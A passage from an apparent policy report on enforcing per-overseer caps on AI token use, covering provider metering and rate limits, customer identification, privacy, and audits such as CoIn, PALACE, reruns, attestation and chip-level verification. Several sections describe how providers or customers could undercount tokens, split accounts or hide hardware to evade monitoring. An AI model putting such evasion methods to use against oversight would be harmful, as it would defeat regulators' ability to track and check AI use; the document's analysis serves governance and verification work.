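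The defender's argument works better for agents with broad authority, such as those that spend weeks negotiating contracts or managing a budget. These agents need to handle unfamiliar situations, where narrow distilled models are weakest, and their work has no natural unit that a regulator could count instead of compute. A regulator could cap compute for those agents and have the insurer report how many claims it settled, whichever model settled them.

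## Usage meters and rate limits at cloud AI providers

Companies that sell access to AI models already count their customers' tokens and limit how many each customer can use per minute. A regulator could use these counts to cap tokens per overseer for models that providers run on their own computers. But providers count tokens by account, and one account can cover a whole company.

### How a provider meters a request

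Suppose the insurer has Claude settle a claim. The insurer's software sends Anthropic the claim file and a secret key that identifies the insurer's account. Anthropic estimates how many input tokens the request will use and checks the account's rate limit. If the insurer is over its limit, the software receives an error and has to try again later. Otherwise, Claude works through the claim, and the software receives the answer with a count of the tokens used. Anthropic uses this count to bill the insurer.

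The record has separate counts for new input, text written to the cache, text read from the cache, and output, including how much of the output was reasoning. *Beyond Training* finds that AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google and OpenAI also meter tokens for each request. OpenAI gives the number of reasoning tokens but shows customers only a summary of the reasoning, so they can't check the number by counting the tokens.

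Suppose the claim's 50,000 tokens consist of 30,000 tokens of cached policy wording, 12,000 of new documents, 6,000 of reasoning and a 2,000-token letter. The record includes all of them, but Anthropic's *Rate limits* explains that text read from the cache doesn't count towards the input limit. The claim therefore uses 12,000 tokens of the insurer's input limit and 8,000 of its separate output limit. For customers with priority capacity, Anthropic has also used a weighted count, in which a token read from the cache counts as a tenth of a token. Under that count, the claim would use 23,000 tokens.

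A regulator could base a cap on any of these counts. A cap of 100 million tokens would cover 2,000 such claims if every token counted, about 4,300 under the weighted count, and 5,000 if cached text didn't count at all.

### How much of the technology exists

Samar Ansari of the University of Chester based the 20 ratings in *Beyond Training* on documents from AWS, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, mostly from May 2026. Token accounting, account identification and rate limits are among the 15 methods with the highest rating for readiness. That rating means that a major provider sells or uses the basic technology, not that the method would satisfy a regulator or withstand cheating.

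Measuring the energy used by each request received the lowest rating. Data centres have power meters, but none of the four companies gives customers an energy figure for each request. An inspector could therefore compare a provider's token total with a whole building's electricity use, but not with the electricity used for one insurer's claims.

Ansari also rated each of the 20 methods against different kinds of opponent. Against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, Ansari rated 17 as inadequate and three, including rate limits, as offering partial protection. Ansari's reason for rating rate limits as partial protection is that such a state would still need a commercial platform to operate at commercial scale. That seems doubtful for a state with enough chips of its own.

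An insurer that buys tokens from a provider is a much easier case. Thirteen methods are adequate against users with few resources, six against users with moderate resources and three against the most capable users. These ratings mostly concern misuse, such as tricking a model into giving forbidden answers, so they don't directly show how well a provider could enforce a cap. But a customer could spread its requests over many accounts to get around a cap, which is one of the threats Ansari considers.

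Ansari assigned all the ratings, and a second person independently checked the readiness of seven methods. They agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 when larger disagreements counted more and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. With only seven methods, changing one rating could move the 0.74 figure by about 0.13. Nobody rechecked the ratings against opponents. Ansari searched the companies' documents by keyword instead of reading them in full, and the AWS guide alone was about 4,800 pages long.

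These weaknesses matter little for token accounting and rate limits, which any customer can see in use, but they matter more when judging how well a method would withstand a determined opponent.

### Rate limits as existing caps

In May 2026, *Beyond Training* reported that Anthropic's limits ranged from 30,000 input tokens a minute in the lowest tier to 10 million in the highest. A company using the lowest limit all day would process 43.2 million input tokens, less than half the allowance of one of the insurer's claims managers. At the highest limit, it would process 14.4 billion, the allowance of 144 managers.

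Anthropic now publishes three standard tiers, each with rate limits and a monthly spending cap. The table gives the input limits for most models. The figures in the last column are based on a price of $15 per million tokens, the average in The Pragmatic Engineer's calculation for Meta, with the spending spread over 30 days.

| Tier | Input tokens a minute | Managers' allowances at that rate all day | Monthly spending cap | Managers' allowances the spending cap would buy |
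|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 million | 29 | $500 | 0.01 |
| Build | 5 million | 72 | $1,000 | 0.02 |
| Scale | 10 million | 144 | $200,000 | 4.4 |

Most customers running at their full rate limit would reach the monthly spending cap long before the month ended. API use then stops until the next month unless Anthropic agrees to a higher limit. At $15 per million tokens, the insurer's twenty managers would spend about $900,000 a month, though cached text would lower the actual bill. If the bill stayed above $200,000, the insurer would need the Custom tier, which has no monthly spending cap and whose customers arrange their limits with Anthropic. The companies that delegate the most to AI may therefore have no published limit.

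Companies can also process more tokens than a single listed rate limit would allow. Each model or group of models has its own limit, so a company in the Scale tier that used all nine listed groups could process 84 million input tokens a minute. Over a day, that would equal the allowance of about 1,200 managers. Caching raises the total further. If 80 per cent of a company's input came from the cache, it could send five times as many tokens as the stated limit.

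Anthropic says it uses rate limits to reduce misuse and manage capacity. A provider can raise such limits when it gets more chips, but a cap on delegation to AI would have to stay the same. The lowest published limit is now 2 million tokens a minute for most models, about 67 times the lowest recorded in May, although new customers may start below it.

The effect of a limit also depends on the period it covers. Anthropic's limits work like a bucket that refills continuously rather than resetting at fixed times. If a manager's bucket held 100 million tokens and refilled at 100 million a day, a manager who started with a full bucket could use 200 million tokens in 24 hours, enough for 4,000 claims. A strict limit of about 69,000 tokens a minute would prevent this, but a manager whose claims all arrived during an eight-hour day could then settle only 667 of them, and the insurer would struggle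 with the surge in claims after a hailstorm. OpenAI already sets limits per day as well as per minute, and a daily limit would suit the insurer better.

### From accounts to overseers

Anthropic's closest equivalent to a per-overseer cap is the workspace. A customer can divide its account into workspaces and set a lower rate limit for each. The insurer could give every claims manager a workspace, and each response from the model would identify the workspace that used the tokens. Anthropic also lets software read an organisation's limits, so an inspector with access could check all twenty limits remotely.

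However, the insurer sets these limits and can raise them at any time, up to the organisation's overall limit. It could also put two managers' claims through one workspace. The existing meters would need at least three additions before a regulator could use them as a cap.

A register would link each accountable overseer to the accounts, workspaces or keys whose tokens count towards that person's cap. Its entries would need dates, because managers go on leave and change jobs. If several managers shared an account, the insurer's software would have to attach an overseer's number to each request, and the provider would reject requests without one.

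If each provider counted only its own usage, a manager with a cap of 100 million tokens could use 100 million each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The providers could send their counts to a central system that stopped all three when the total reached the cap, but that system would have to work within minutes and keep running. It would be simpler to divide the allowance in advance. The insurer might assign 60 million tokens to one provider and 20 million to each of the others, and each provider would enforce its own share without knowing the manager's usage at the other two. However, a manager who ran out at one provider couldn't use tokens left over at another until the insurer changed the split.

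A single provider may sell through several channels. AWS's *Rate limits and quotas* explains that Anthropic manages the limits on Claude Platform on AWS, where entry-level limits apply to each workspace. A company with twenty workspaces there would apparently get twenty entry-level limits. Anthropic could add this usage to what the company buys directly only if it recognised that both accounts belonged to the same customer.

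If the insurer buys claims software with a model built in, the model's provider sees the account of the software firm, which may serve fifty other insurers. The insurer might pay a fixed fee per employee and never see a token count. The regulator could require the company that runs the model to count the tokens, which would avoid counting the same tokens at each step. It could also require every company between that one and the insurer to pass on the overseer's number. Any company that removed the number would have its requests rejected.

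Cloud marketplaces are a natural place to enforce such a rule because every request made on them goes through their systems. *Beyond Training* lists 20 methods, ten of which would be main tools for a marketplace, more than for a national regulator, an international agreement or industry self-regulation. Marketplaces already impose conditions on other companies' models. For example, Google requires 60 days of logging for some Claude models on its platform, regardless of Anthropic's own practice.

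### Hosted models and rented chips

The insurer could also rent chips from a cloud company and run an open-weight model on them. The cloud company would know how many chips the insurer rented and for how long, but not how many tokens the model produced.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies could help governments oversee AI by protecting AI systems from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers are doing and cutting off customers who break the rules. The study focuses on very large users and leaves out services that sell access to ready-made models, though it says the same roles could apply there.

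| What the company can find out | Provider of a hosted model | Company that rents out chips |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name and payment details | Yes | Yes, though customers can fake some details |
| Tokens of each type | Yes | No |
| Which model the customer uses | Yes | Not normally |
| Number of chips and hours | Only for its own systems, which many customers share | Yes, from billing records |
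| How hard the chips work | Yes, for its own systems | Some companies measure this |
| Text of the requests | It passes through the provider's systems | Not normally |

A cloud company could estimate a customer's compute from hardware records, as the EU's guidelines let developers do for training, but it would have to assume how heavily the chips were used. Heim and colleagues suggest using memory traffic, power consumption or counters in the chips for a more exact estimate.

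If the insurer processed its claims on 46 H100s running at a tenth of their top speed, the chips would do about 4 × 10²⁰ operations a day, which is the combined allowance of its twenty managers. In an example about training, Heim and colleagues assume that chips run at 34 per cent of top speed. A regulator who used that figure would overestimate the insurer's compute by a factor of 3.4 and conclude that it needed 68 managers.

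Even a correct compute figure wouldn't show how many claims the insurer settled. For the same rental bill, one H100 running at a tenth of its top speed could settle 864 claims a day with the insurer's original model or 2.16 million with its distilled one.

Cloud companies may be able to tell what type of work a customer is doing. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software used measurements from the chips to distinguish ten kinds of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. They warn that the conditions were simpler than in a commercial data centre, and that even a 5 per cent error rate could be too high if each mistake led to a report to a regulator. The method also couldn't show whether a language model was settling claims or drafting emails.

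The study's argument that customers couldn't easily evade a threshold by splitting work between clouds depends on the size of frontier training runs. If the threshold is set just above the largest current models, a developer of the next generation would need about ten times as much compute, and so more than ten large providers to stay under the threshold at each. Coordinating one training run across them would be slow and conspicuous. The insurer, however, could easily send half its claims to another cloud, because each claim is a separate job. The regulator would need totals across chip-rental companies too, and couldn't rely on the difficulty of splitting work to deter anyone.

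Some AI developers own the data centres they use, so no independent provider keeps records of their usage. For these cases, Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower protections or direct inspections. Any provider could also report usage falsely, even if its meter works well.

### Rules on identifying customers

Know-your-customer rules require banks to establish who their customers are. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed similar rules for companies that rent out AI compute. The US government would set a compute threshold and adjust it over time, and cloud companies would keep records on customers above it and report high-risk ones. The threshold is meant to cover only developers of frontier models, so a per-overseer cap could use the same identity checks but would need a far lower threshold.

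The US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule in January 2024, under the executive order on AI that President Trump later revoked. The rule would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*. Critics quoted by Heim and colleagues said that checking every foreign customer would do little against cyberattacks and would harm privacy and the competitiveness of American clouds.

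The government doesn't appear to have adopted the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

Since then, the US has required identity checks mainly through its controls on chip exports. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China and Macau with case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that exporters must meet know-your-customer conditions to get a licence under this policy, and that the administration has attached similar conditions to other deals one at a time.

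A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes further by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting round export controls by using chips remotely in third countries. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the result as much closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres abroad.

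Data centres would struggle to comply with the rule without finding out who ultimately owns their customers. That information would also help a regulator add up the tokens an insurer bought through several subsidiaries. But because the rule is about foreign companies and chips, it gives data centres no reason to record which employee is responsible for an American insurer's account. The EU AI Act has no general requirement for cloud companies to identify AI customers either.

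*Beyond Training* cites banking as a somewhat encouraging precedent, because companies there check customers and monitor enormous numbers of transactions. That system took more than thirty years to build and depends on cooperation between over 200 countries and territories. Without similar cooperation, an insurer could buy tokens from a provider in a country that didn't report them.

### The privacy objection

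People use AI for medical questions, legal problems and private letters, so government metering of their requests sounds like surveillance. Ansari argues that checking individual requests is legally closer to monitoring communications than to financial reporting, and that it is unclear whether privacy laws would allow as much monitoring as enforcement would require. Political support for overseeing a few training runs might not extend to overseeing everyone's daily use of AI.

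Cloud AI providers can total their customers' usage without reading the text. Heim and colleagues make this argument for rented chips: cloud companies can estimate the amount and general type of computation from information they mostly have already, without looking at customers' code or data. Hosted models make this even easier because the usage record contains only numbers. OpenAI can bill approved customers by the token even when they use an option under which it keeps none of their content.

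A provider could share less than the total. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. For a per-overseer cap, the provider could store the daily counts and tell the regulator only when a manager exceeded it. The register could use numbers instead of names, and the provider wouldn't need to know whose number was whose.

Even a daily count for each manager would show who was away on Tuesday and who handled the most claims, and the insurer could use it to judge staff performance. Under EU law each manager's count would be personal data, so the regulator would need a legal basis for using it and a limit on how long anyone could keep it.

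The reply also works only if the cap counts all tokens alike. A regulator that wanted to exempt emails and meeting summaries and count only the tokens used to settle claims would need someone to sort the tokens by use. The insurer could label its own requests, but it would have a reason to label claim refusals as correspondence, and an inspector could check the labels only by reading some of the files.

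## Audits for a token tax and checks on dishonest reports

False token counts would undermine a tax on tokens just as they would a cap. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on the tokens that AI companies sell, and it describes the checks in more detail than any proposal for a cap. The cloud company that runs the model would count the tokens, calculate the tax and report it to the government. The government would have three kinds of audit available and would move to the next whenever one failed.

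### The three stages of the tax audit

In a black-box audit, the auditor can see the cloud company's logs but not how the model works. Cloud companies already record how much compute their customers use and whether it is for training or inference. Irwin and colleagues propose that they also log tokens, so that the tax authority could compare the developer's figures with an independent record. This would expose a developer that declared 1 billion tokens when the cloud company had logged 2 billion. But if the developer owns the cloud, the record would not be independent. Irwin and colleagues also leave open how an auditor could verify hidden reasoning tokens, or detect that a developer had secretly run a different model from the one it declared.

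If nobody can verify the token count, the tax authority would use a norm, the average number of tokens that a model of that type uses per run. A developer that reported suspiciously few tokens would pay tax on the norm instead. The auditor would need to know only which model ran and how often. But proving which model ran is also an unsolved problem, and someone would have to keep the averages up to date for every type of model and every language.

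For the hypothetical insurer, a norm of 50,000 tokens per claim would turn the token cap into a cap of 2,000 claims a day per manager, however many tokens the model actually used, so the regulator might as well cap claims directly.

In a white-box audit, the developer has to show an outside auditor how the model generated its output, including the tokens it used. Irwin and colleagues say this is the only stage that would work today, but they would keep it as a last resort because developers want to protect their intellectual property. EU law has a partial precedent. Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, note that the AI Act gives authorities access to a high-risk system's source code when other checks have proved insufficient. However, source code alone wouldn't show how many tokens the system had used.

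The tax auditors might never look at the insurer, because the tax would apply to final consumption and so could exempt tokens that a business buys to provide its own services. Companies that run open-weight models on their own machines have no cloud company to audit them. For these cases, Irwin and colleagues suggest research into an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware.

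### Who gains from a false count

A provider that bills by the token earns more if it overstates the count. The same text can often be split into tokens in several ways, so a provider could report "Morocco" as three tokens ("Mor", "oc" and "co") when the model had produced it as one. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that this can be profitable even if the provider discloses the probabilities from which the model chose each token. Providers have more room to cheat on hidden reasoning because the customer never sees the text.

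Customers have a reason to complain about inflated bills. A tax gives the developer a reason to bill customers for a high token count and declare a low one to the tax authority, which could compare the two. A cap removes this check because the insurer also wants a low count.

Suppose a provider processes 4 billion tokens for the insurer in one day, twice what its twenty managers are allowed. At $15 per million tokens, the bill is $60,000. The provider could instead record 2 billion tokens at $30 per million and collect the same amount. The invoice would match the meter, and neither company would have a reason to complain. The only clue would be the price, so a regulator should compare what the insurer paid per token with the provider's usual rates.

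A large provider would risk a lot by falsifying records for one insurer. Collusion seems more likely with a small reseller, and an insurer that runs its own model could falsify the records itself.

### Audits of hidden reasoning tokens

Researchers have designed several audits for token counts, nearly all to catch providers that report too many. One of the best developed is CoIn, which Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested on reasoning from DeepSeek's R1.

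In CoIn, the provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks and uses software the auditor chooses to convert each token into a numerical fingerprint. It then calculates a hash of each fingerprint, a short code that changes if the fingerprint changes. It hashes these codes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one code is left, which it gives to the auditor. The auditor can later request a few randomly chosen fingerprints and the hashes needed to recalculate the final code. If the result matches, those tokens were in the provider's original record.

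A provider could still have padded the record with fake tokens, so CoIn also uses small neural networks to check whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the blocks fit the answer. When the provider added three fake tokens for every genuine one, CoIn detected up to 94.7 per cent of cases. When 10 per cent of the tokens were fake, it detected 40.1 per cent. It also flags some honest providers, which then have to reveal the reasoning to clear themselves.

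CoIn wouldn't detect undercounting, because a provider could leave out half of the blocks before calculating the hashes, and every token in the record would still be genuine and relevant.

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes PALACE, a method that doesn't need the hidden text. A small language model reads the request and the answer and estimates how many reasoning tokens came between them. In one version, estimates were within a third of the true number 88 per cent of the time for general questions, but only 58 per cent of the time for coding. Errors partly cancelled out over many answers, and the estimated totals were off by about 5 to 17 per cent.

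This approach could catch undercounting, because a report far below the estimate is as suspicious as one far above it. It might also be accurate enough for the insurer. In the earlier breakdown of a claim, only 6,000 of the 50,000 tokens were hidden reasoning, so an error of 17 per cent in the hidden tokens would change the total by only about 2 per cent. But nobody has tested PALACE on insurance claims, and it learns from examples that the provider supplies. A provider that planned to undercount could supply examples with some of the reasoning missing.

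Velasco and colleagues audit the visible text. Their auditor sends requests as a customer would and uses the model's probabilities to calculate how many tokens each answer should contain on average. It keeps a running score, which starts at 1 and changes after every answer:

new score = old score × (1 + λ × (reported tokens − expected tokens))

where λ determines how strongly the score responds. The auditor flags the provider when the score passes 20, which keeps the chance of accusing an honest provider below 5 per cent. In tests, the method caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers. If a provider reports too few tokens, the score falls and the provider looks especially honest. A regulator could reverse the sign to look for undercounts, but a provider that undercounted only for the insurer would treat the auditor's requests correctly and pass.

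| Audit | What the auditor needs | Result against overcounting | Use against undercounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Fingerprints of hidden tokens | Up to 94.7 per cent caught when fake tokens outnumber genuine ones three to one | None |
| PALACE | Requests, answers and training examples from the provider | 58 to 88 per cent of estimates within a third of the true number | Possible for large undercounts, if the examples are honest |
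| Velasco and colleagues | Visible text and the model's probabilities | Caught within about 70 answers | Only if redesigned |

*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) presents another audit for inflated token counts. In *Token Inflation* (2026), Hoque, Zhang and colleagues conclude that no audit can guarantee that a count is accurate if the audit's evidence comes from the provider.

Undercounting the visible text is harder, since anyone with the claim file, the letter and the tokenizer can count those tokens. The insurer and its provider would gain far more by leaving whole claims out of the records. A regulator could look for omitted claims by taking letters that claimants received and asking for the token record behind each one. If a tenth of the letters had no record, a random sample of 44 would include at least one such letter 99 per cent of the time.

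### Attestation, recomputation and proofs

The checks in this group test whether a computation happened as the provider says. With attestation, secure hardware signs a statement about which program it ran. Hoque and colleagues describe a secure meter that would count tokens as it turned them into text and sign a receipt for each request. The receipt would verify the count for visible text but not for hidden reasoning, because the meter can't check whether the tokens it receives are the ones the model produced. A provider that wanted a low count could generate the reasoning elsewhere and send only the final answer through the meter. To prevent this, the model would have to run inside the attested system. Hoque and colleagues haven't built such a system, and they note that it would require trust in the hardware's manufacturer.

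An auditor can also rerun a sample of requests. If the provider had left some reasoning out of its records, the rerun would produce the missing tokens. But even if the records are honest, two runs of the same model can differ slightly. Chips round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that these differences mostly aren't random. Repeated runs gave identical results when the chip type, software, model and number of requests processed together were the same. The exceptions were some compressed models, whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips on ordinary processors, so an auditor wouldn't need identical hardware. It has worked on a model with 4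 billion parameters but doesn't yet handle the mixture-of-experts design that most frontier models use. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, instead compare the provider's tokens with those from a trusted copy of the model that starts from the same random seed, and allow for small differences.

The auditor doesn't need to rerun much because, as with a manager's checks on claims, the chance of finding a problem depends almost entirely on the size of the sample. With 3,200 samples, an auditor has a 96 per cent chance of catching a provider that falsifies one record in a thousand. Cankaya calculates that rerunning 3,200 requests of average length would take about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for a day's traffic on OpenRouter. Rerunning 44 of the insurer's claims would take about 0.1 per cent of its daily compute and have a 99 per cent chance of revealing a problem that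 affected one claim in ten. But the auditor would need the model and the claimants' files, so a developer might insist that the reruns take place in a secure facility.

Rounding may also reveal requests that the provider never recorded. In Cankaya's tests, adding a request to a batch often changed the rounding of the others. If a batch held twelve requests and the insurer declared only eight claims, the auditor's rerun with those eight might not match. The mismatch would show that the batch was a different size, but not what the other requests were.

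This clue isn't always there. Batch size stopped affecting the results when the model was reading texts longer than about 4,000 tokens, and the insurer's files are ten times that long. It affected them more reliably when the model was writing. Some software, including DeepSeek's for its V4 models, gives the same result for any batch size, so a regulator would have to forbid such software. The insurer could also run its undeclared claims in a separate batch.

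A zero-knowledge proof would let a provider prove that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model or the claimant's file. These proofs are slow to produce. *TensorCommitments* (2026) puts the time for a large language model at minutes per query. If a proof took two minutes, proving all 40,000 of the insurer's daily claims would take 56 machines running around the clock. Proving a random 44 would take one machine about an hour and a half. Claims of 50,000 tokens would probably take much longer than an ordinary query, but proving a small sample might still be practical.

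### Comparing tokens with chip-hours and electricity

A regulator could check whether the declared tokens fit the hardware without examining individual requests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this compute accounting. Inspectors add up the work a data centre has declared and compare it with the most its chips could have done. If little capacity is left over, there was no room for a forbidden training run. Even for training, the declared work doesn't always match what the chips did. A data centre might declare a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵, because they repeated some calculations to save memory.

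Suppose the insurer rents 46 H100 chips, runs its original model on them all day and declares 2 billion tokens. The regulator can estimate the true number from the rental bill:

tokens = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × share of peak achieved ÷ FLOP per token

The bill shows that 46 chips ran for 86,400 seconds, or 1,104 chip-hours. The regulator has to guess how close the chips came to their peak speed, and whether they used 16-bit numbers or 8-bit numbers, which double that peak.

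| Assumption | Tokens a day | Claims a day | Managers needed under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent of the 16-bit peak | 1.0 billion | 20,000 | 10 |
| 10 per cent of the 16-bit peak | 2.0 billion | 40,000 | 20 |
| 34 per cent of the 16-bit peak | 6.8 billion | 135,000 | 68 |
| 50 per cent of the 8-bit peak | 19.9 billion | 397,000 | 199 |

The highest estimate is twenty times the lowest. The last row uses the assumptions that MIRI's technical governance team applies to training and calls "realistic but optimistic". Chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training, so the true figure is probably nearer the top of the table, but the regulator can't assume that. Caching widens the range, because if the chips could reuse all 30,000 tokens of policy wording in each claim, they could settle up to two and a half times as many claims.

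Electricity use doesn't narrow the range much. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply about one kilowatt per H100, so the insurer's chips would use about 1,100 kilowatt-hours a day at full power. That works out to between 0.06 and 1.1 watt-hours per thousand tokens, depending on the row. A power meter would be more useful for showing when the chips were idle.

The regulator could get a better estimate by running the insurer's own system at full speed for an hour and counting the tokens. If that estimate was accurate to within 20 per cent, it could still be off by 8,000 claims a day in either direction, equal to four managers' allowances. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that researchers still need to work out how to predict the efficiency and power use of a given AI workload.

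More detailed electrical measurements may show what kind of work a chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200, including some in which training was hidden among ordinary requests to a model. An undeclared insurance claim would be much harder to spot this way, because processing it is the same kind of work as processing a declared one.

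### Verification between states

Governments that don't trust each other would need stronger checks than a domestic regulator would. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to be housed in a declared facility. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to these facilities. Checks there would be continuous and could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work. If inspectors couldn't verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

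Because the draft allows existing AI services to continue, the inspectors would mainly look for prohibited training. One way to prevent it is to connect the chips with slow cables, because training needs much faster connections than inference. The insurer wouldn't notice the slow cables, since each of its claims is a separate job. An inspector could be confident that a data centre was only running an old model without knowing whether it had settled a thousand claims that day or a million.

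According to the draft's notes, checking whether someone is creating a new AI is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. The notes describe the difficulty of monitoring inference as unclear but likely to grow as models improve. Chips that could report securely on their own use might reduce the need for inspectors, but the notes cite an estimate that ideal versions would take two to five years to develop.

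Some private businesses already have permanent government inspectors. The US nuclear regulator keeps two at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American meat companies can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. Placing an inspector at every insurer that has its own server would be a much larger undertaking.

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into checking declared uses of AI chips and ruling out undeclared ones, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Three of their six layers of verification are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. They think states could eventually become confident in such a system, but that it will probably be possible to get around the technical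 layers until research has made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, although their effectiveness is uncertain.

These layers are for projects that use thousands of chips for months. The layers that rely on people may be the easiest to adapt to a claims department, where an employee might well know about a second server that a satellite couldn't detect.

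Inspectors could also monitor the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices that would record a hash of everything entering and leaving. An auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the hashes. A decision has to leave the server before it can affect a claimant, so the devices would also record hashes of traffic from undeclared claims. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

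### True counts, hidden hardware and the right overseer

To enforce a per-overseer cap, a regulator would need to know whether the declared count is true, whether the insurer has declared all its hardware, and whether the tokens belong to the manager named in the records. The table shows how much each kind of check could help.

| Check | Is the declared count true? | Is all the hardware declared? | Do the tokens belong to the named manager? |
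|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of hidden tokens | Partly, mainly for overcounts | No | No |
| Attestation | Yes, if the whole model runs inside the attested system | No | No |
| Reruns or proofs of a sample | Yes, for recorded requests | No | No |
| Chip-hours and electricity | Only within a wide range | No | No |
| Network monitoring | Helps to find unrecorded requests | Only at known sites | No |
| Chip registers and inspections | No | Mostly, for large clusters | No |
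| Whistleblowers and interviews | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

Regulators have the best tools for checking a declared count. A provider that stored the right records and allowed random reruns would struggle to falsify many of those records without getting caught. Most of the necessary methods exist, at least as prototypes.

Hidden hardware is a bigger problem for a cap than for a treaty on training. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft treaty would leave unmonitored in one cluster, would take two years to train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP. At a tenth of their peak speed, the same chips could settle about 35 million claims a day with the insurer's distilled model. They would cost around $500,000, which an insurer could easily afford.

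None of the technical checks can show who is responsible for a claim. The insurer's software could assign 2,000 claims a day to each of the company's twenty managers, including one on holiday. The token count would be accurate, every server could be on the register, and a rerun of any claim would match. A digital signature would show only that someone had used the manager's key. To find out whether the manager had overseen those claims, the regulator would have to compare the records with staff rotas and ask the manager about a few claims chosen at random.
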